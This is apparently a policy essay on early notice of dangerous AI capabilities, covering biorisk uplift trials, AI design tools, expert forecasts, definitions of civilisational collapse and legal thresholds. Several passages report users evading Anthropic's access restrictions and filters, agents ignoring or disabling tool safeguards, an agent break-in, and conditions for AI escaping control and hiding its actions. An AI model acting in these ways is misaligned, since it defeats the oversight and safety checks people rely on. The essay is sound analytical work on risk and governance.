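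Reflection compared its model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that people could already use, rather than with the internet alone. This makes sense for a company deciding whether its own release would add to the danger. But if every company compares its new model with the last one released, each can truthfully report a small increase in danger while the total increase grows large. A government would also need a comparison with no AI.

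### Designing something new

An expert who wants to create a novel agent already has the laboratory skills that a novice lacks. The expert's problem is finding a design that does something no existing organism does, when there are more possible designs than anyone could test.

Biological design tools help with this search. They learn patterns in proteins or genomes, much as a language model learns from huge amounts of text which words tend to follow one another. Some predict what shape a protein will take or what a mutation will do. Others propose new sequences that should have a property the researcher asks for. One of these, ESM3, produced a working fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58% identical to that of the closest known one. The same ability is very useful in medicine, because a protein that binds tightly to a chosen target may be the start of a drug.

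In 2025, researchers moved from designing single proteins with AI to designing whole viruses. They used two models, Evo and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. Chan and colleagues report that laboratory tests yielded 16 viable viruses whose genomes differed substantially from known ones. This showed that an AI model can write the genome of a working virus. We can't judge how reliable the method is from the number of successes alone, because reliability also depends on how many designs failed.

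Designing a bacteriophage is still far from designing a human pathogen. The researchers started from a small natural virus, and Chan and colleagues cite later work suggesting that Evo 2 produces viable genomes only when they closely resemble known ones. They also point out that a new sequence isn't necessarily dangerous. A weapon able to cause a pandemic would need several harmful traits together, and a design that improves one could weaken another. According to their review, no published study has shown AI designing a novel human pathogen that worked in experiments. OpenAI's results for Astra are consistent with this, since the model fell short on all four tests of how much it could help experts.

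Within a few years, researchers have moved from using AI to predict proteins to using it to design simple viruses. This public record is better evidence of where the field is heading than of present danger. Other work could be going unpublished, since nobody would expect a weapons programme to publish.

The makers of these tools are also different from the companies that most proposals for early notice cover. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. It examined 57 of the most advanced and found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. A law that applies only to frontier developers would miss most of these tools, many of which anyone can already download.

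Some developers take precautions. Evo 2's developers, for example, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later recovered a modest version of the ability this was meant to prevent, so leaving out the data isn't enough by itself.

### When AI agents run the design tools

Until recently, many of these tools were hard to misuse because using them took skill. A user had to know which tool suited the problem, prepare the data in the right format, write some code and interpret technical output. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry body for frontier developers, explains how AI agents could change this. An agent is a general-purpose model that can plan, use other software and carry out a long series of steps. A person could describe a goal in ordinary language, and the agent could choose the tools,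 run them, interpret the results and try again.

This weakens the division between novices and experts. The agent can help someone with little training without any new knowledge of biology, because it only has to operate tools that already contain the specialist knowledge. An expert is more likely to gain speed, or the ability to combine several tools that would normally take a team to run. According to the brief, however, an agent might reduce the practical work without changing the underlying scientific difficulty.

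The Forum calls its findings preliminary, and they come from consulting experts rather than from an experiment. Experiments elsewhere give them some support. Chan and colleagues describe a set of tests called ABC-Bench, on which every AI agent tested outperformed the median human expert at several computer-based biology tasks. In three checks in a real laboratory, code written by one of OpenAI's smaller models successfully directed a robot. Chan and colleagues also report that Claude designed new proteins on its own, which researchers then made and found to work. All of this was legitimate research that didn't involve weapons.

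Agents make a model's abilities harder to report. The Forum warns that an agent combined with a biological tool may have abilities that don't show up when a company tests either one alone, so it wants developers to test them together. Even then, the result would hold only for the tools that existed at the time. Suppose a company tells the government in March that its model can't help with a certain kind of design, and a university releases a better tool in June. The same model might now be able to help, although the company has changed nothing, and the government wouldn't learn of this from a single notice at the time of discovery.

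Safeguards inside the tools may not solve the problem either. The Forum cites RAND experiments from July 2026 which suggest that AI agents may ignore or disable these safeguards. It advises putting protections at several points, including the general-purpose model, the software around it and the companies that make DNA.

### Five cases at Anthropic

Trials test what people can do when researchers ask them to try, so evidence of what some people attempt on their own has to come from other sources, such as companies' records of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse.

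It includes five biological cases. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the users got past regional access restrictions and hid the purpose of their research. The work involved infectious diseases and included possible gain-of-function research. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* adds that the company didn't identify the researchers or institutions involved.

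The cases are evidence that people doing sensitive biological research wanted Claude's help enough to evade the company's rules, but they don't establish that anyone was building a weapon. The same experiment can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme, and a scientist in a blocked country might hide their location just to use the product. Hiding the purpose of the research is more suspicious, but a scientist might also do this to stop a filter from rejecting legitimate work.

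The five cases also don't show uplift. The users were apparently researchers who might have managed the same work without Claude, and nobody has published a comparison of such work with and without it. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, so the number of cases isn't an estimate of how often this happens. Company records also wouldn't include people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

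The five cases involved models from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines, not its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The stronger models' safeguards may have deterred people, these users may have had no access to those models, or Anthropic may have failed to notice. Still, the cases show that some people were interested in misuse before the most capable models were in wide use, and that the developer could see it. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. Such reports give a government information about actual users that no test before release can provide, but they come only after someone has tried.

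### Skill, materials and testing

Sceptics think these studies make the danger look larger than it is. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the evidence on both language models and biological design tools, and found it immature and often speculative. It called for a clear account of how AI would raise the risk and a reliable way to test that account. Hong and colleagues have since run the kind of trial that was missing, and its main result supported the sceptics' view.

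Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs practical laboratory skills, which people develop over months of failure. They also need equipment and materials, some of which suppliers control. And they need to find out whether the product works, which is especially hard for a novel agent. Researchers could test the AI-designed bacteriophages on bacteria in a dish, but there is no equally quick and safe way to learn whether a new virus would spread between people, and a computer's prediction is a poor substitute for a test.

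The trial in Massachusetts left out several of these obstacles. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, but only about one participant in seventeen finished the core tasks. An attacker would have to do the same work and also overcome the obstacles that the trial left out.

Lack of hands-on skill may be a smaller obstacle than experts believe. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more than half of the group without AI managed one basic technique that the trial's designers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Chan and colleagues also describe an analysis in which researchers argue that the importance of hands-on knowledge is overstated. Those researchers found that current frontier models could accurately guide a user through recreating a known virus. However, Hong and colleagues'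 trial shows how large the gap can be between giving a novice accurate guidance and the novice following it successfully. Laboratory robots might eventually narrow that gap, since they could carry out written instructions without the user needing practical skill.

The sceptics have a strong point about materials, because an AI model can't remove the need for DNA synthesis. Chan and colleagues call synthesis a critical control point because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. They warn that AI-designed sequences could strain screening methods that look for similarity to known threats, although the Forum notes that upgraded tools catch some of them. How well this protection works depends more on companies and governments than on the ability of any one model.

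A more general disagreement is about how the obstacles combine. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the danger by dividing an attack into stages. As an illustration, if an attack had six independent stages and the attacker had an even chance of getting through each, the chance of completing all six would be 1 in 64. If AI made success at one stage certain, the chance would double to 1 in 32, and the attacker would still almost certainly fail. Sceptics take roughly this view of the help that chatbots give with information.

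Now suppose that AI raises the chance of success at each stage from 50% to 70%. The attacker's overall chance goes from under 2% to about 12%, more than seven times as high, yet a trial of any one stage would find only a modest benefit. The sceptics are right that a single strong result, such as a high score in virology, is weak evidence about a whole attack. But small improvements across many stages could matter a great deal, and a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' could easily miss them.

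The risk also depends on who the attacker is. Most trials study people working alone with no training, so the evidence is best for the attackers who are least likely to succeed. Chan and colleagues expect that an organised group could do more with the same information by pooling its members' skills and equipment. States already have skilled scientists, so AI might add proportionately less to what they can do, but a small improvement to a serious programme could be worse than a large improvement to a hopeless one. GovAI's lessons recommend piloting studies of experts now, and predict that these will be much harder to design.

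### What forecasters make of it

No experiment can measure the yearly risk of a man-made epidemic, so the available estimates are people's judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The institute asked them for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI models reached certain abilities.

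The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect that until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had already reached that level by April 2025.

In a different scenario, where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% and thought safeguards would lower it to 0.4%. The safeguards were to keep model weights closed and protect the models against attempts to trick them, and to legally require DNA companies to screen their customers and orders. Companies can do some of this alone, but only governments can create the legal requirement.

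A later survey gives a reason to doubt that the risk is now 1.5%, even though the ability has arrived. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial, after o3 had matched the virologists. They also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, counting outbreaks that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was again 0.3%. The two groups were different people, so this is weak evidence, but the second group doesn't seem to have thought that a high test score made an outbreak five times as likely.

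Participants in the first survey underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, while those in the second overestimated what novices would achieve with AI. The median forecast in the second survey was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and the 30 forecasters chosen for their track records were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. Experts may forget how hard their own work is for a beginner. However, the groups were small, and Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from one result.

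Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the real figures, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected a repeat of the trial in 2026 to find a success rate of 7% with AI, rising to 11% by 2030. But if a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

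The forecasts behind these medians vary widely. In the first round of Parry and colleagues' survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. All the estimates also include accidents, such as a laboratory leak that has nothing to do with AI.

The surveys can still give a rough idea of p, the probability in the inequality for early notice. The first survey's rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points a year, and it covers every model with the ability and every way someone might misuse it. If 1% of that rise depended on what happened between one developer discovering the ability and releasing the model, p would be about 1 in 8,000, close to the 1 in 10,000 in the earlier illustration. The 1% is a guess, and an epidemic that kills 100,000 people would do far less damage than Covid-19 did. With the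 second survey's smaller numbers, p could easily be ten times lower. A written report would still be worth its cost if officials could use it to prevent even a small part of the loss.

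## What would count as an ability to cause civilisational collapse?

The forecasters were estimating the chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Civilisational collapse would be thousands of times worse and is harder to define. Some writers define it by the number of deaths, others by whether governments, food supplies and power grids still work.

### Definitions with and without numbers

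The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives one of the few definitions with figures. It defines "civilizational devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or as a fall of more than 50% in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom set the bar below human extinction because he wanted to know what would justify drastic measures, such as far more surveillance or a world government. He argues that even people who distrust such measures could reasonably accept them to prevent something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. By the same reasoning, the bar for a duty to give notice should be lower still, because a written report to an agency intrudes on people much less than mass surveillance does.

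The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", but gives no figures. This wording is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. An earlier version of the bill also included "destroy", according to the summary in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). Dropping the word changes little, since anything that destroys civilisation also harms it. Congress defined existential risk separately, as the potential for human extinction.

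An official would struggle to apply this wording to an AI model, since reasonable people could disagree about whether even Covid-19 set civilisation back. Congress wrote it for a different purpose. It wanted the Department of Homeland Security to report every ten years on such risks over the following 30 years. That schedule suits slow-changing risks such as supervolcanoes better than AI models, which companies replace every few months.

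Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out the first assessment at the think tank RAND. Their report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, defines collapse as a fairly rapid social and political breakdown that destroys much of a society's stability, generally with mass death, economic decline and the disintegration of government.

Collapse is different from extinction. Some researchers define extinction as a population of zero, others as one below about 5,000. But collapse could lead to extinction, for example if the survivors could no longer protect themselves from an asteroid. Some scholars also group extinction with any collapse from which humanity never recovers, because both would permanently prevent most of what people might have achieved. Willis and colleagues note that people might not know in advance whether a given collapse would be permanent.

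Another common threshold is the death of 10% of humanity, or about 820 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute used it in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Several recent AI laws use a threshold of 50 deaths.

| Event | Deaths | Share of people alive today | Multiple of 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in several recent laws | 50 | less than 0.000001% | 1 |
| Epidemic in the first survey of forecasters | 100,000 | 0.001% | 2,000 |
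| Covid-19 to the end of 2021, World Health Organization estimate | about 15 million | 0.2% | 300,000 |
| 10% of humanity | 820 million | 10% | 16 million |
| Bostrom's threshold | 1.23 billion | 15% | 25 million |

Bostrom's economic threshold is also far outside recent experience. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so losing half of that for a decade would cost over $500 trillion, more than 30 times Rosen's estimate of the cost of Covid-19.

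A law with a threshold of 50 deaths also covers civilisational collapse. But if a developer reported only that a model had met that threshold, officials wouldn't know whether to prepare for a local attack or a global one. The developer would also need to say how large it thinks the harm could be.

### How an engineered pandemic could do it

Bostrom imagines a technology that lets five semi-skilled people, working for a year, make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release. He compares this with a technology that lets the same five people make one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive the nuclear technology, but he thinks the biological one would probably bring down civilisation within a few years, because only one group anywhere has to succeed. He expects some group would try, noting that the cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought biological weapons.

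The comparison explains why an ability can be dangerous even if few people could use it. The more damage one incident does, the fewer people need to have the ability before it threatens everyone. But Bostrom's biological agent is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that anyone could make it. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence for judging the risk from an engineered one. Hong and colleagues' trial has since added some evidence about novices, but recreating a known virus is a much smaller task than making an agent like Bostrom's.

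Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues used simulations to estimate that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, with far fewer deaths in most years and far more in a few. At that rate, such pandemics would take about 330 years to kill as many people as 10% of today's population. To cause collapse, an engineered pandemic would have to be far deadlier than ordinary ones, or do its damage by making other things fail.

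### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which don't yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each main type of molecule, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms.

Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so the scientists feared that a mirror bacterium could evade much of the immune defence of people, animals and plants. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it. If it found enough food, it might spread through the environment largely unchecked. It could threaten harvests and ecosystems as well as people, which makes it a more direct route to collapse than most diseases.

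The scientists thought it would take at least a decade before anyone could make a mirror bacterium. They recommended that research with this goal stop unless there was compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for it. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror life themselves. In 2025, scientists and policymakers met at several conferences to discuss which research to restrict, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Other researchers worried that restrictions would spread to individual mirror molecules, which could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The scientists had not asked for a ban on those molecules in their original warning.

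The evidence for this route is theoretical, because nobody can test how a mirror bacterium would behave without making one, and it might grow badly in nature. Still, this is an unusually good example of early warning, because the scientists described the danger years before anyone could create it, when stopping meant giving up research plans rather than withdrawing a product. An AI system that could do much of the missing research would shorten the time until someone could make a mirror bacterium, and the system's developer might be the first to know that this had happened.

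### Attacks on infrastructure

Modern societies depend on electricity, water, communications and payments, which also depend on one another. An attacker who disabled many of them in many countries at once might also disable what engineers need to repair them. In the 2022 Act, Congress listed the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" among the consequences of a global catastrophic threat.

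Experience suggests that collapse by this route alone would be difficult. Spain and Portugal restored power within about a day of their blackout in April 2025. Ukraine's government has continued to function through years of Russian attacks on its electricity grid. An attacker would have to do more damage than that in many countries, and keep doing it faster than people could repair it.

The danger is greater if infrastructure fails during another disaster. In a severe pandemic, for example, many of the people who run power stations and deliver food might be ill or afraid to go to work. Willis and colleagues list interactions among hazards as one of four factors that change the overall risk. A developer that tests its model separately for biology and hacking could miss the combined danger, because neither ability alone would look sufficient to cause collapse.

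### AI systems beyond human control

An AI system might also cause collapse without any human attacker. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, worked with two colleagues to test the hypothesis that AI could not conclusively threaten humanity with extinction. He explains the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The group concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave some people alive, but that extinction through a pandemic was plausible, though immensely hard to bring about. An AI would need four things:

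- an objective that involves causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to continue without people to maintain it

Vermeer's group excluded societal collapse because they wanted to study only human extinction. Collapse would require less than extinction. An AI that depended on human engineers could not finish killing humanity, but it might do enough damage to bring down many governments before it stopped working. Collapse could also happen without an AI aiming at extinction, as a side effect of a struggle over who controls computers and power supplies. So Vermeer's conclusion that extinction is very hard to cause is only weak evidence that collapse is too.

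Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that losing control is the decisive step, because an AI would then have billions of years to carry out its plans. This is a good reply if the loss of control is permanent, but its permanence is the most disputed part of the argument. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence that AI agents can escape their limits, but it doesn't show that they could resist a determined effort to stop them.

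*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) uses a much wider definition of a dangerous model. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development. He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, can substantially help to develop another model that does, or could be modified to do either.

Barnett's definition covers models that come before the dangerous one, when a government still has time to act, but almost any strong model might qualify. Many companies want their models to speed up AI research, and nobody can be sure how far that would go. A ban triggered by this definition would be extremely restrictive. The definition is a more reasonable basis for notifying a government, though an agency that received a notice about every strong model would have to work out which ones mattered.

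Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of AI catastrophes, and little rigorous modelling. They listed ways to respond to and recover from pandemics, such as developing countermeasures faster, but marked this category as not applicable to AI because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. A notice about an AI's ability to escape control could therefore help a government with prevention, but officials would have less idea how to prepare in case prevention failed.

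### Losses without a second chance

People make most technologies safer by learning from failures. After an aeroplane crashes, investigators find the cause and airlines change their practices. This works because the rest of the aviation system survives the crash. It would not work if the first failure destroyed the institutions needed to investigate it and act on the findings.

Insurance fails for a similar reason. An insurer can pay for a house fire because most of its customers' houses don't burn down in the same year. In a collapse, nearly all its customers would have losses at once. The insurer, its own insurers and the banks that hold their money might no longer exist, so even a very high premium would buy no real protection.

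Victims also could not rely on suing the developer afterwards. Liability is already a weak deterrent for a large pandemic, and after a collapse there might be no company to sue or working court to hear the case. Precautions would have to come earlier, while courts and agencies can still enforce them.

Some decisions about AI are hard to reverse even before anything goes wrong. Bostrom writes that humanity can invent but cannot "un-invent". Barnett rates both the development and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Anyone who has a model's file can copy it, and he argues that a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. He would therefore rather prevent the training of such models than control their use. If developers only have to notify the government once they discover the ability, the notice may come too late to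 prevent training.

But people can still learn from smaller failures. The Hugging Face incident caused nothing like a collapse, and investigators have studied how the agents behaved. If smaller failures usually come before large disasters, people could learn from reports of those failures some of what they would otherwise learn from the disaster itself. A pathogen might be released without any such warning, so testing AI models before release matters more in biology.

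### What developers can test instead

Whether a model could cause collapse depends partly on the world outside it, including how well DNA companies screen their orders and how quickly governments respond, so no laboratory can measure it. The same model could be catastrophic in one country but manageable in another with stronger defences. A developer can measure only the model's contribution, so it looks for abilities that could start a chain of events leading to collapse.

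In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that testing for every possible misuse would take too much effort. They want evaluators to begin with abilities that could enable or simplify the creation of something transmissible that could cause a pandemic in people, or a similar disaster in animals or plants. They give lower priority to toxins and to diseases that don't spread. They acknowledge that this differs from ordinary laboratory safety, which pays more attention to common, smaller accidents.

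Pannu and colleagues also advise testing whether a model can help produce dangerous properties, whatever organism they appear in, rather than building the tests around a list of known pathogens. Lists make rules easy to follow and work well for controlling who can possess a dangerous organism. But biologists increasingly combine parts from different organisms, and a list can't include a novel agent that nobody has thought of. A model might be judged safe on every listed pathogen and still be able to help design something worse.

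Like OpenAI, Pannu and colleagues support testing models on harmless proxy tasks, with a threshold set in advance and a specified action for the developer to take if the model crosses it. They also suggest a secure system for developers to share their evaluations with each other and with governments, because some companies keep the contents secret to avoid helping attackers.

Their approach would identify some abilities that never lead to disaster. When they published, researchers had fully demonstrated and validated only one of the example abilities on their list. But if careful tests found that most biological models lacked these abilities, governments would have a good reason to leave those models alone.

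*Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, argues that evaluators should consider accidents as well as deliberate attacks. It adds that there may be little opportunity to stop a harm on this scale once it begins. This suggests a workable standard for when to tell governments. A developer would report an ability that could plausibly start a harm that spreads faster than institutions can contain it, and would not have to predict that civilisation would collapse.

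### Tiny chances of vast losses

Critics object that arguments about collapse can justify anything, because even a tiny probability of a vast loss gives a large expected loss. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises his victim an enormous reward in return for the wallet. If the victim thinks there is any chance the promise is true, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the exchange look worthwhile.

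The objection is much stronger against arguments about extinction than against arguments about collapse. Suppose a notice would prevent 1% of a loss of 820 million lives. It would save about eight lives on average if the loss had a one-in-a-million chance of happening without the notice, but less than a hundredth of a life if the chance were one in a billion, which would justify very little. An argument about extinction might also count the people who would never be born, and assume that they would number a million times today's population. Preventing 1% of that loss, at the same one-in-a-billion chance, would save 82,000 lives on average, which could justify very expensive measures. The case for early notice is more secure if it relies only on people alive now.

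Tiny probabilities can also support the opposite conclusion, since delaying a model might have a one-in-a-billion chance of delaying a vaccine that would have prevented a collapse. If nobody has evidence for either possibility, multiplying their probabilities by enormous losses doesn't help anyone decide what to do. This is another reason to require notice only when a model reaches a capability threshold.

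However, people can also be too quick to call a risk negligible. Bostrom describes Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't contribute. When experts calculate that a disaster has almost no chance of happening, the chance that they made a mistake may be higher than the chance they calculated.

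In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered further calculations, which indicated that it wouldn't happen, and the project continued. Even a small chance of such an immense loss justified a report and more analysis, because both took little effort, but stopping the project would have needed stronger evidence. Vermeer similarly opposes shutting down AI development over a highly uncertain catastrophe, because people would lose its benefits, but he supports research on AI safety and better monitoring for pandemics.

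### Societies that survived the Black Death

Another objection is that a pandemic that kills 10% or 15% of people might be a horrifying tragedy without being a collapse, because societies have survived worse. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in the mid-fourteenth century. Governments, churches and courts continued, and in parts of Europe the surviving workers later earned higher wages. Vermeer writes that human societies "soldiered on" after past plagues.

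The Black Death is a good argument against defining collapse by deaths alone. On many estimates, it killed enough people to meet Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's population. But by Willis and colleagues' definition, it didn't cause a general collapse in Europe, because the main institutions survived. A developer or agency that measures by deaths should treat the number as a sign of an event's severity, not as a prediction that society would fall apart.

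It's less clear that a modern society would do as well. Most medieval Europeans lived in the countryside and grew food near their homes, while a modern city depends on deliveries, electricity and specialists who are hard to replace. But modern governments have vaccines, know how diseases spread and can pay people to stay at home. Covid-19 seriously tested these systems and they held, though it killed a far smaller share of the population than the Black Death.

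An engineered disease might also be worse than any natural one. The US National Academies reasoned in a 2006 report, cited in the 2024 version of Pannu and colleagues' paper, that evolution can limit how deadly a pathogen becomes, since killing hosts too efficiently may harm the pathogen's own survival. That limit wouldn't constrain someone designing a weapon. They concluded that people could probably engineer agents as virulent as natural ones, or perhaps far worse. But a very deadly disease may spread less well, and nobody has demonstrated a design that avoids this problem. Past pandemics therefore make collapse look difficult but don't rule it out.

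History also includes societies that did not survive. Bostrom points to the Indigenous peoples of the Americas, for whom European ships and weapons were in effect a civilisation-destroying invention made elsewhere. Diseases from Europe killed a large part of many populations while invaders took their land and overthrew their governments. It's hard to separate the effects of the epidemics and the conquest, but together they destroyed states that might have recovered from either alone.

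## Where do developers and lawmakers draw the line?

If developers must report an AI ability, they need a line they can check their models against. Lawmakers and companies base such lines on the computing power used to train a model, the size of the harm it could cause, or what it can do in tests.

### Computing power

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, covers a model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it, including any later fine-tuning. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure.

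A developer can estimate how many operations training will take before it starts. The usual rule of thumb is to multiply the model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹³) operations, or just over 10²⁶. Regulators can compare this figure with the developer's chips and electricity use. Computing power is therefore an easy way to decide which developers must test their models, because it doesn't require agreement on what biology score is dangerous.

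The amount of computation used in training is a poor way to decide which models are dangerous. ESM3, the protein-design model, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a hundredth of California's threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models that learn mainly from biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The ability gained from a given amount of training also changes. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before. A fixed threshold will therefore exclude a growing number of capable models, while still covering large ones with no unusual skill in biology.

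OpenAI has since suggested another general measure, perplexity. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on capability limits, based on perplexity combined with other tests, and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score means better predictions. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options.

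Unlike computing power, perplexity measures what the training achieved. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A model's score on general text also reveals little about its abilities in biology. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

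### Size of harm

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

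New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments in 2026 replaced this with California's figures, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which has no figures. The definition covers significant effects that can spread at scale, whether on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the code, developers must always assess four categories of risk, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

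Companies and researchers have often chosen much higher figures for the harms they want to prevent. One set comes from *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property damage |
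| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property damage |
| EU code of practice | no figure | no figure |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Karnofsky's criterion | no figure | a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion |

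OpenAI uses two definitions at once. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a second document published in May to explain how the company meets the new laws, sets the line at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The financial threshold in the company's own Preparedness Framework is more than a hundred times higher. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense without posing a severe one under the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

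A definition based on harm makes a law's purpose clear and doesn't go out of date when training methods change. But, as with civilisational collapse, no laboratory test can measure the harm, because it depends partly on the world outside the model. SB 53 also sets no probability at which a risk becomes material, so two companies with identical test results could reasonably disagree about whether their risk is material.

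Karnofsky's criterion connects the size of a loss with its likelihood. A 1% chance of losing $100 billion and a 10% chance of losing $10 billion both give an expected loss of $1 billion, so it makes sense to set a lower probability threshold for the larger disaster. But his paper doesn't put numbers on "nontrivial" or "substantial", and he expects such judgements to keep depending partly on how much risk people will tolerate.

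### Tested ability

A capability threshold comes closest to what a government would want to know, because it describes what someone could do with the model, but that description is hard to turn into a test. OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model within the framework's scope, using pass marks it chose in advance. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a slower investigation, such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. The company's leaders make the final decision about safeguards.

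The thresholds are written descriptions of how a model could help novices or experts make weapons, and the pass marks are only clues to whether a model has reached them. The table gives the main biological thresholds with the date of each version, because companies revise them often. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026.

| Company and threshold | What the model can do | What follows | Promise to tell a government |
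|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Give a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | None in the main text |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole engineering process without a person | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | None in the main text, though OpenAI would contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness |
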